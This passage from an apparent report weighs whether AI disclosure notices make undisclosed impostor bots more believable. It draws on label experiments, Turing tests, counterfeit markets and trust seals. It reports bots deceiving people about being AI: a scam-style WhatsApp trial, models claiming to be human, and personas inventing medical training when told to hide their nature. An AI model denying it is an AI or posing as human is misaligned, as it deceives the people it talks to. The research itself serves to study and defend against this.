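The studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. "Did a human make this?", "Did this happen?" and "Would you share it?" can have different answers for the same post. Sanderson and colleagues found that a label changed people's view of who had made an image without changing their view of whether its content was true. A missing label might likewise persuade the woman that Daniel is human without persuading her that his investment is sound. But the results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that she might not separate the two judgements.

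The share of false items that are labelled should also matter. In the probability model, a missing flag is stronger evidence that an item is true when people believe that nearly everything false gets flagged. The effect was larger when Pennycook and colleagues flagged three quarters of the false headlines than when they flagged half. But they had also made the warning bolder, explained the policy and asked about sharing instead of accuracy, so the larger share may not explain the difference. An experiment that varied only this share would be more useful for judging disclosure law, because the law is meant to raise it.

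A headline also gives few clues to whether an AI wrote it, while a picture may contain a misshapen hand or show an event that the viewer knows never happened. People who have such clues rely less on a label. More convincing fakes contain fewer clues, so results from the images of 2024 may understate the effect with better ones.

Much of the research on AI labels can't show whether labelling some images makes unlabelled ones more credible. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, but each participant saw only one post. The experiments could therefore measure how a label affects the post that carries it, but not how it affects the next post someone sees.

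### Labelling the genuine items as well

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. Another group in their sharing experiment saw "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones. For this group, an unstamped headline was one that nobody had checked, and it was as likely to be false as true.

The implied truth effect disappeared. Participants were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% among people who saw no stamps. Only 16.0% thought that unstamped headlines had been verified, down from 38.3% when "FALSE" was the only stamp. This fits the theory of disclosure, in which silence becomes a bad sign once honest senders can prove their quality. However, the experiment tested how the remedy affected willingness to share, so the effect on belief is less certain.

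It also reduced people's willingness to share true headlines that nobody had checked, from about 41% to 35.2%. If platforms labelled human-made pictures, photographers without the right camera or software could lose credibility in the same way.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label for images. YouTube already has a similar note, "Captured with a camera", which appears when signed data in a video file confirm its origin. Unlike the "TRUE" label, which concerns a story's accuracy, a "human-made" label would show only how someone produced a picture. The stolen photographs of Daniel came from a camera, so if they kept their signed data, they could correctly receive the label, which might make his false name more believable.

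### From ten minutes of posts to three weeks of Daniel

If people fell for fraud at the same rate as they believed survey posts, these results would show how far encounters with impostors must fall to cancel the effect. Unlabelled AI images in the German study scored about 0.27 on average, so a gain of 0.011 is a 4% rise, which about 4% fewer encounters would offset. Offsetting the three-point rise that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found would take about 10% fewer encounters. Offsetting the extra sharing of unstamped false headlines would take about 18% fewer.

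There is little reason to expect fraud to follow those numbers. The participants risked nothing by being wrong, and the researchers asked them to judge whether each post was true or real. Nobody asks the woman to make that judgment when Daniel first writes to her. She has more at stake and so more reason to be careful, but she is also lonelier than a survey-taker, or at least hoping for a friend. Both image studies also blurred the account names to stop familiar sources from affecting the answers, but an impostor's success may depend on that familiarity.

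The German study and the survey in the US and the EU also can't show how seeing AI notices every day for years affects people. Each took participants about ten minutes, and both took place more than a year before Article 50 began to apply. The German participants were also unusually young and good with the internet. Their average age was 31, and only 0.5% were 65 or older.

Unlike a picture, an unlabelled bot such as Daniel can also make false claims about itself. His operators could have him complain about all the bots on the app before the woman he is talking to thinks to ask whether he is one. That would falsely imply that he is human, and a survey about unlabelled pictures can't measure how much more convincing it would make him.

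## Experiments on bots that admit or hide what they are

Unlike a fake picture, which only has to look right, Daniel has to keep a conversation going for weeks and get past any question about what he is. Experiments with chatbots have tested whether people notice a hidden bot, whether disclosing the bot protects them, what drawbacks disclosure has, and whether well-known models identify themselves as AI when asked.

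### Spotting a hidden bot

Most of the evidence on detection comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then guesses which one is the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that judges did no better than this against three suitably prompted AI systems, and sometimes did worse. The games lasted five minutes, and 284 people took part in eight rounds each, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites the result for GPT-4.5 playing a persona: judges picked it as the human over the real person in 73% of games.

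Those games were in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training data, and tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The judges could ask anything, with no time limit, but only 17 of the 36 identified the person, while 16 picked the model and three were undecided. With so few judges, the true rate of identifying the person could be nearly two in three.

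The Finnish judges were least accurate when they relied on language style, and those judgements were wrong more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and a word like "gonna" as signs of a person. Questions about memories and feelings worked somewhat better. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. The woman on the language app would probably learn more by asking Daniel about his worst day at work than by studying his typos, though the Finnish judges who asked personal questions ended up less confident in their answers.

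Bots may still be easier to detect in speech. People who judged spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were correct about 73% of the time. A bot that impersonates a real person may also have to fool people who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a bot from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. These participants picked the real author over the bot in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to rule out guessing.

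All these judges knew they were looking for an imitation. The woman has no such warning, so their results may overstate her chances of noticing.

### A week with an undisclosed bot

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a situation much closer to Daniel's in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed they were in a study of online relationships and that both partners were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was a bot, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typos and paused before replying. Both followed a plan based on romance scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

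On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The bot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also said they trusted the bot more than the human, and they sent it most of their messages.

Some volunteers had doubts during the week. One asked the bot whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a bot, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But it may also mean that the clues were visible all week and the volunteers had no strong reason to act on them. If so, expecting some strangers to be bots might have protected them.

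The trial is stronger evidence that a bot can keep up the deception for a week than that it outperforms a human fraudster. The human partners weren't practised criminals, and they recommended a different app from the bot's. Installing a free app also risks far less than investing savings. None of the bots disclosed what they were, so the trial can't show how much a notice would have helped.

### What a notice does for the person who reads it

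A notice would probably ruin Daniel's scheme but not stop the fake "AI adviser", which already gives one. For that kind of deception, the useful evidence is about whether people resist an argument once they know an AI wrote it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 1,601 Americans, run in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed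 it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

However, the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages and chosen topics on which few people hold strong views, so readers had little reason to reject a sound argument because of who wrote it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept lies from a labelled AI. It does suggest that a label won't make them much more resistant to an argument that looks well supported, as the adviser's invented returns might.

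Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label made readers more doubtful. In mid-2024, they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it.

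Both studies therefore found that labels barely change opinions. Their results differ on accuracy, where Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect. The wording of the labels may explain the difference, since "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than "ChatGPT", which only 58% of the British public had heard of at the time.

Two of the British results are also relevant to whether notices teach people to be careful. The label did not make readers more worried about online misinformation in general. It lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short text about how common AI-generated content is. The text may have made the label less alarming, or it may have made people doubt the unlabelled article too.

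### What honesty costs the discloser

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who admit to using AI lose some trust. The people admitting it included analysts, professors and artists. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to the audience not knowing which parts of the work the person did, or who is responsible for the result. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins summarise that work in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (April 2026) and add their own experiment.

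Sahebi and colleagues had 547 people read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to help, or had left the writing entirely to AI. They rated the messages that involved AI as less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful, but said it was important to disclose AI use. The researchers call this the *disclosure paradox*, and warn that it gives people a reason not to disclose.

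The penalty may also depend on what else people think they are looking at. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written either by a person or by AI. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) report in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in that study only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the *Replicant Effect*.

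A disclosure norm creates the same kind of mixture on the language app. Suppose the language school earns $1,000 a month from its practice bot and loses a tenth of its users when the bot discloses what it is. Disclosure then costs the school $100 a month, and a school that cared only about money would disclose only if the expected penalty for silence were higher. Daniel's crew avoids that cost by staying silent and hardly has to worry about the penalty.

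If the school also stops disclosing its bot, users who spot an undisclosed bot can no longer assume that it is an impostor. Enforcing disclosure against ordinary businesses therefore helps against fraudsters that enforcement can't reach, because it keeps honest businesses disclosing their bots.

The same penalty may limit trust in AI in general. A fake adviser that admits to being an AI should lose some trust too, however good a reputation honest assistants have built. But these experiments measured trust in people who had used AI, or were thought to have. A bot that says it is a bot leaves no doubt about who did the work, so its penalty could be quite different.

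### Whether models admit it when asked

Someone who suspects a bot can ask, but many people don't. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of their replies, and in 37% they did not probe the partner's identity at all. Direct questions were especially uncommon in dating conversations, where people more often asked for something like a video call. The researchers suggest that people didn't want to offend a real match.

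The researchers then put 573 of the direct questions to 17 text models in spring 2026. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an online date, but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was AI. The table gives the estimated share of replies in which selected models clearly said they were AI.

| Model | Developer | Clear admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 92% |
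| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 52% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 31% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 8% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1 suggests developers can greatly improve this behaviour. Developers have released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date.

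Across the whole evaluation, 35% of replies claimed to be human and 20% were evasive, so a reply without a clear admission isn't always a lie. Claude Opus 4.6's 66% admission rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 34% of its replies all broke Anthropic's rule against Claude denying that it is an AI.

Averaged across models, bots admitted to being AI least often in dating scenarios (17%) and financial scams (23%), where people most need to know, compared with 40% in customer service. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly admitted to being AI only about 40% of the time when asked with the least effective wordings. Someone who gets an unclear answer should probably ask again in different words.

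Models admit to being AI much less often when they are given a persona. In *Disclosure By Design*, most of the six text models admitted it nearly every time when they played a plain assistant, but less than half the time when they had a human name and age. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, found a similar drop in 16 open-weight models. Diep didn't ask the models directly whether they were AI, but asked how they had acquired their expertise. They mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of replies without a professional role, and in 36.2% with one. When playing neurosurgeons, they did so in 24% of replies, and some described medical training they never had.

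Diep also tested adding one sentence that told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. The neurosurgeon persona then admitted to being an AI 66.6% of the time, up from 22.7%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the rate only to 26.2%. A business that wants its bot to be honest can therefore fix much of the problem itself by adding the more specific instruction.

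Someone running a deceptive bot will instruct the model to hide that it is an AI, and most models still comply. Gressel and colleagues told three models from 2024 and 2025 to pose as human, and none admitted to being an AI in 300 attempts. Even the better models in *RealityTest* usually hid that they were AI when instructed to.

In the example of 100 accounts, suppose all the honest bots have disclosed, leaving 60 people and 10 impostors, and the woman asks one of the remaining accounts whether it is an AI. If impostors' bots admit it 10% of the time, a denial lowers the chance that she is talking to an impostor only from 14.3% to 13%. If they admitted it 92% of the time whatever their operators wanted, a denial would lower that chance to 1.3%. A denial would then be useful evidence that an account is human, at least until crews switched to models they had retrained to lie.

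### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether using honest bots makes people easier to deceive. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to bots that disclose what they are or bots that don't, and later measure how each group treats a bot that hides what it is. No such experiment appears to have been published.

The nearest evidence is weak. *Inverse Turing Bench* reports that in Jones and Bergen's games, frequent chatbot users were not consistently better or worse at spotting the machine. In *RealityTest*, people with more experience of AI were slightly more likely to ask directly whether their partner was a machine. Frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so neither result isolates the effect of using honest bots. Both studies also told participants that a partner was or might be a machine. This largely rules out inferring from a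 missing notice that a partner is human, because a judge who knows that one of two partners is a bot can't conclude that both are people.

Among participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study who saw no label in July 2024, 39% thought that a human had written the message, 31% thought that an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The absence of a label therefore did not convince most of them that the author was human. A missing label meant much less then than it did after Article 50 began to apply two years later. It would be worth measuring the 39% again, because a rise would suggest that people now treat a missing label as stronger evidence of a human author, although other changes in AI since 2024 could also explain it.

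The full experiment looks feasible. Gressel and colleagues got an ethics board's approval to deceive their volunteers for a week, and a request to install a harmless app is a safe stand-in for a fraud. The main obstacle is the number of participants required. If 46% of people comply with a hidden bot's request, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56%, and about 1,560 for a rise to 51%. Some of the silent partners would also have to be real people. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether participants had become better at recognising bots or just warier of every stranger.

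## Evidence from counterfeit markets

No experiment has tested whether honest bots make deceptive ones more believable. Markets for counterfeit goods offer a rough substitute, since counterfeiters also rely on the reputations of others. Economists have measured the effects of fakes entering a market of genuine goods and, in one case, of an honest seller entering a market full of fakes.

### Fakes that fool the buyer and fakes that don't

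Economists call a counterfeit *non-deceptive* when the buyer knows it is fake, like a $20 Rolex that a tourist buys at a street stall. A *deceptive* counterfeit is one the buyer believes is genuine, such as a malaria pill with no medicine in it. Only deceptive counterfeits resemble impostor bots, because Daniel earns nothing from people who know he is a bot. The nearest equivalent to the street-stall watch is a companion chatbot whose users know it is a machine.

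The tourist can still use her watch to deceive other people. Qian (2006), in *Pricing and Marketing Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters and Imitators*, describes buyers who knowingly choose fakes so that their friends will think they are rich. A man who has an AI write his dating app messages is doing something similar, because he knows he is using an AI and the person reading them doesn't.

The best-known estimate of the trade's size, from the OECD and the European Union Intellectual Property Office, covers both kinds of counterfeit. It puts international trade in fakes at $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world trade. The estimate is based on customs seizures, so it depends on what officers look for and find. It doesn't measure how many buyers were fooled, which is the number needed for a comparison with impostor bots.

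### Why a good name attracts fakes

In 1988 the economists Gene Grossman (not the Grossman of the apple-box example) and Carl Shapiro modelled trade in counterfeits. They assumed that buyers who can't judge quality in advance rely on the maker's record. A firm with a good record can therefore charge more than its product costs to make. This premium rewards the firm for past quality and gives it a reason to maintain it.

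The premium also attracts counterfeiters. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $25 to make and sells for $40. A counterfeiter who makes a poor copy for $8 and sells it as genuine earns $32 a pair, more than twice the real maker's margin, and has no reputation to lose. Likewise, the more people trust a real assistant, the more scammers can earn by using its name, so an honesty norm that works makes it more profitable to impersonate the companies that follow it.

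*Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits* (Qian, Gong and Chen, 2013) models a market in which some buyers can spot a fake and others can't. In the model, counterfeiters profit from passing as genuine only while buyers believe that fakes are rare. Once fakes make up a large enough share of the market, the genuine maker finds it worthwhile to pay for a feature that counterfeiters can't match, and competition eliminates the counterfeiters' profits.

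However, the maker may not spend the money on what buyers most need. Buyers can judge a product's appearance before they pay, but not how well it works, so the model predicts that a maker facing deceptive counterfeits will invest more in appearance and less in function than it would without them. Qian and colleagues point out that drug companies have given their pills distinctive colours and shapes without changing the active ingredients. An AI company with many impersonators might likewise pay for a more recognisable badge instead of a more honest model.

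### What fakes did to Chinese shoe brands

Yi Qian, an economist, tested ideas like these with records from 31 shoe brands operating in China between 1993 and 2004. Around 1995, after a series of gas explosions, food poisonings and other accidents, the Chinese government moved inspectors to more dangerous products. The agency responsible for fighting counterfeits cut the share of its resources spent on shoes from about 11% to 2%. Many more counterfeiters then entered the market, especially to copy brands that had poor relations with the agency. Qian used the differences in these relations to separate the effect of the fakes from counterfeiters' habit of copying brands that already sell well.

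Counterfeits raised sales of a brand's high-end shoes by about 63% and cut sales of its low-end shoes by about 53%, according to *Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2011). The fakes advertised the brand, and some people who discovered it that way wanted the quality of genuine shoes. But the fakes were also a close substitute for the cheapest genuine shoes and took many of their buyers.

These figures measure the effects on brands, not on the people who bought fakes. They suggest that a company can do well from its expensive products while counterfeiters use its name to cheat people. An AI developer in that position would have less reason to spend money on stopping impersonators. However, a fake shoe may be better advertising for the real brand than a fake assistant used to steal from someone's bank account.

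But genuine makers responded by buying better leather and importing Italian machines to press patterns into it. Qian found in the 2006 draft that their prices rose about two years after the fakes arrived. In one estimate, prices were 17% higher even after allowing for the cost of making better shoes, which suggests that makers were partly using price to signal that their shoes were genuine.

Brands also opened licensed stores, which had to display an official certificate. This was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a counterfeiter who opened a fake licensed store would have shown inspectors where to find them. In the published version of the study, *Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters*, Qian (2008) concludes that such measures reduced sales of counterfeits.

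Price became a weaker signal over time, probably because anyone can put a higher price on a shoebox. Once counterfeiters raise their prices, buyers can't learn much from the price, but a licensed store is still hard to copy. A bot's disclosure is more like the price than the store, because a deceptive bot can easily copy it.

### An honest seller in Ugandan villages

The Chinese studies show how fakes affect genuine sellers. An experiment in Uganda tested the reverse by sending an honest seller into markets where many shops sold fake malaria medicine. *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2022) reports that about a year later, the share of existing shops selling fakes had fallen by more than half compared with villages without such a seller.

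The honest seller was a local woman working for Living Goods, a charity, or its partner BRAC. According to a 2020 manuscript by Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues, the researchers picked 49 of 99 villages at random. In each, a saleswoman went door to door with health products, including genuine packs of the standard malaria treatment at 20–30% below local shop prices.

The researchers sent customers into the shops to ask for malaria medicine for a sick uncle. They tested six pills from each purchase with a laser scanner that compares a pill's chemical make-up with that of a genuine one. They counted any pill that failed the test as fake, whether it was counterfeit or had spoiled in storage.

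In villages without a saleswoman, 26.3% of the shops sold fakes. A saleswoman's presence lowered that share by 15 to 17 percentage points and the shops' prices by about 16%, almost to her own. The effect on quality was clearest for shops within 2.5 kilometres of the villages she served, and there was no sign of it beyond 5 kilometres.

Fewer shops were selling fakes, though some may have stopped selling the medicine instead of switching to genuine pills. The study was too small to show how much each change contributed to the decline.

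### How buyers could catch a dishonest shop

The saleswomen had no training about fake drugs, and there is no sign that they warned anyone about them. Villagers could hardly have spotted the fakes by eye. When ten surveyors inspected the packs and pills, their guesses explained only 3% of the variation in quality. Price was little help either, because fake and genuine medicine cost about the same.

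Villagers could see whether people got better, but the outcome was hard to interpret. Most people in the region treat a fever as malaria without a test, and many of those fevers have another cause. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which these other illnesses sometimes clear up without treatment and sometimes need a different medicine.

| Other illnesses in the village | Customers who take genuine pills | Customers who take fake pills |
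|---|---|---|
| Clear up without treatment | All recover | Some recover |
| Need a different medicine | Some recover | None recover |

If a village has only one shop selling pills and some of its customers recover, nobody can tell whether the pills are genuine. If a saleswoman starts selling genuine pills there too, villagers can compare the two sellers, because their customers face the same illnesses. If all of her customers recover and half of the shop's are still sick, the shop's pills are probably bad.

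This changes whether cheating pays. Suppose a shop saves $2.70 on each fake dose, and a customer's future business is worth $4. If villagers catch a lone shop half the time, cheating costs it an average of $2 in future business, so it sells fakes. When the saleswoman arrives, her low prices might reduce the value of future business to $3, but villagers now always catch a cheat. The shop would lose $3 to save $2.70, so it switches to genuine pills. If her prices reduced that value to $2, the shop would keep selling fakes until its customers left.

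This works only if the new seller is honest. If two shops sell fakes, their customers do equally badly and nobody learns anything from comparing them. The model therefore predicts a weaker effect from an ordinary profit-seeking competitor, though the experiment did not test this.

### More trust, but fewer fakes

The saleswomen's arrival also made households about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest existing shop sold fakes. This resembles trust in AI as a class, since one honest seller improved the reputation of others, presumably including shops that still sold fakes.

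But the extra trust was justified. The number of shops selling fakes had fallen by more than half, and households bought about as much malaria medicine from the shops as they would have otherwise. By the arithmetic used earlier for Daniel, halving encounters with impostors offsets a doubling of their success rate, and trust in the shops grew by much less than that. The experiment is therefore evidence that honest sellers can make people both more trusting and safer, as long as they drive out enough of the dishonest ones.

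### When buyers misread the results

In an early draft, Björkman-Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2012, updated 2013) suggest that the remedy worked less well where villagers misunderstood malaria. They found that most households held mistaken beliefs about how the disease spreads, such as that people catch it through direct contact with someone who has it. Other infections do spread that way, and many clear up without treatment. Someone who mistakes one of them for malaria may take a fake pill, recover and conclude that the pill worked.

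In the draft, people with these misconceptions were more likely to trust shops that sold fakes. Where misconceptions were common, shops were also more likely to sell fakes, and the saleswomen reduced fakes significantly less. The 2020 manuscript does not include this test, so the finding is less secure than the main result. But it fits the model, because a shop has little to fear from customers who can't tell that its medicine failed.

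The 2020 manuscript looks at distrust instead. It reports tentative evidence that the saleswomen had less effect on quality where more villagers already believed that their local shop sold fakes. People who distrust medicine sellers in general may also distrust an honest newcomer. Honest bots could have the same problem if people become suspicious of all AI.

### What an honest bot doesn't offer

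The Ugandan saleswoman sold a better product at a lower price, but disclosing that a bot is an AI doesn't make it a better or cheaper companion. The woman on the app wants to meet people, so she won't leave Daniel for the language school's practice bot.

She also can't easily compare results with others. A patient usually knows within days whether a fever has gone, and can ask the neighbours how they are doing. Daniel's victims find out much later and probably don't know one another, so one victim's experience helps the next only if the first reports it and the app acts on the report.

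The biggest difference is that Daniel's operators have no future business to protect. The shop in the example became honest because it would otherwise have lost $3 in later sales. The operators plan to delete Daniel's account once they have the money, so competition from honest bots gives them no reason to change.

The comparison works better for companies that depend on returning customers. If one language school hides its bot and a rival discloses its bot and teaches better, students can compare their progress and switch. That gives the first school a reason to improve, but mainly because its rival teaches better. Disclosure helps by letting students know which results came from a bot.

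Comparison with an honest adviser may also expose a fake "AI adviser" that invents its returns. If the honest adviser's clients can withdraw their money whenever they like, investors can check whether the fake's clients can too. The fake will eventually fail that test, although it might pay out small sums at first to win larger deposits. Investors would learn more from the withdrawals than from either adviser's statement that it is an AI.

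### Codes under a scratch panel

In Nigeria, Ghana and several other countries, some medicines carry a code that buyers can check themselves. The buyer scratches off a panel, texts the code underneath to a free number and receives a reply confirming whether it is genuine. This helps with pills that even a careful buyer can't judge by eye. Once all genuine packs carry codes, a pack without one also looks suspicious.

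However, the reply shows only that the code is valid, and the pills may still be fake. A counterfeiter can copy a code that nobody has checked yet, or print a different phone number that returns an approval for every pack. The system can flag a code when a second buyer sends it in, but only if the first buyer also checked.

There is little good evidence on how often buyers check the codes. Measuring the rate requires both the number of codes checked and the number of packs sold. Buyers may not check because they are ill or have no phone signal, and they often can't scratch the panel until after paying.

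Even occasional checks could deter a village shop. If one in 20 buyers checks, a shop that sells 20 fakes has a 64% chance of at least one customer finding out, and that customer can warn the others. A similar check on the language app would protect fewer of the people who don't check, since Daniel's operators could open another account under a new name.

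## Padlocks, seals and blue ticks: trust marks that fraudsters adopted

Websites and apps have long displayed *trust marks*, which are visible signs, such as padlocks, seals or ticks, that people read as evidence of trustworthiness. Looking for one is quicker than checking a code on a packet of pills. An AI notice could become a trust mark if people start to read "I am an AI" as "I follow the rules". Fraudsters adopted at least three earlier marks, and those cases suggest which kinds of AI label they would want.

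### The browser padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts data travelling between the browser and the site. The padlock meant that nobody in between could read a password, but not that whoever received it was honest. A phishing site, which imitates a bank or shop to steal login details, can encrypt its connection as well as the real bank can.

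Most people think the padlock means more than a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Just 11% thought the padlock meant only that the connection was secure, while 51% thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site. Participants also viewed an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon and 53% of those who saw a neutral one.

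These answers may overstate the padlock's influence, because the survey asked people to think about security. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe an older study of simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password even after the researchers removed the padlock. But in another experiment they cite, more people clicked phishing links or gave passwords to phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. People may overlook a missing padlock more often than they admit and still find one reassuring when they see it.

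A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and certificates had become free. The security firm PhishLabs found that less than 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2016 and almost 25% did a year later, according to APWG (2018), an industry group that tracks phishing. By the third quarter of 2018 the share was 49%, according to Krebs on Security (2018), and in early 2019 PhishLabs put it at 58%.

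The whole web was moving to encryption in those years, so some of this rise would have happened even if phishers had no interest in padlocks. Many phishing pages sit on legitimate websites that criminals have hacked, and those pages gain a padlock when the site's owner adds HTTPS. However, PhishLabs examined HTTPS phishing sites that imitated two of the most targeted brands and found that criminals had registered the domains of nearly three quarters of them. This suggests that many phishers adopted HTTPS deliberately, though not necessarily to reassure victims. Chrome had begun to label sites without HTTPS "Not secure", and a phisher might get a certificate just to avoid the warning.

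PhishLabs' technology chief concluded that having or lacking HTTPS "doesn't tell you anything about a site's legitimacy". That probably goes too far. The padlock became a poor reason to trust a site, but its absence may have become a slightly better reason to distrust one. Suppose that 50% of honest sites had a padlock in 2016 and 80% in 2018 (invented figures), compared with 3% and 49% of phishing sites. An honest site would then have been almost 17 times as likely as a phishing site to show a padlock in 2016, but only 1.6 times as likely in 2018. A phishing site would have been 1.9 times as likely as an honest one to lack a padlock in 2016, and 2.6 times as likely in 2018.

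Browser makers could therefore stop marking secure connections and keep warning about insecure ones. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommended replacing the padlock with a neutral icon that people could click for more explanation, because a small icon can't convey anything as specific as connection security. Chrome made that change in 2023.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. Its seal meant that a site disclosed what it did with personal data and gave users some choice about it. A site could disclose unpleasant practices and still qualify. The privacy policy of one certified site, Maxmoolah, let it share email addresses, and a test address submitted to it received 485 emails a week.

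That example comes from Edelman's (2009) *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, which argues that users took such seals as a general sign of good business practice. To see whether they were right, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. Edelman sat on the company's advisory board. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. The study covered about half a million of the web's most popular sites and counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

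| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman explains the TRUSTe result by *adverse selection*, which happens when an offer mainly attracts the people its provider least wants. Annuities, for example, pay out until death, so they attract buyers who live unusually long. A privacy seal does little for a famous shop that customers already trust, and more for a site they might otherwise avoid. Dubious sites therefore get the seal if the issuer doesn't screen applicants carefully.

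A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Someone who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, although nearly 95% of certified sites were trustworthy.

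The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. This comparison addresses the possible objection that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. TRUSTe (2006) raised other objections to an earlier version of the study. It said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, and that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal. Edelman had named four bad members, and TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme and that a third had never belonged but was on the member list by mistake.

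That mistake shows the list contained errors, but about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy members would have to be there by mistake to bring TRUSTe's rate down to 2.5%. The objection about privacy is fairer, because TRUSTe never promised that its members wouldn't send junk mail. Customers who expected that were reading too much into the seal.

TRUSTe also did little to police its members, who paid it up to $7,999 a year. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe pointed out that it had publicly expelled one company, Gratis Internet, before New York's attorney general sued the company. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks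 between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it rechecked every member each year.

BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules. Its members did better than average, but there were only three failures, so the difference could be due to chance. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

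If the TRUSTe seal was a bad sign, people should eventually have learned to ignore it, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that held it in the past. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and none of its 28 members in January 1998 failed the later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most popular sites.) Until users noticed the change, later members could exploit the reputation that the early ones had built. The same could happen with the AI notice.

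### Twitter's blue tick

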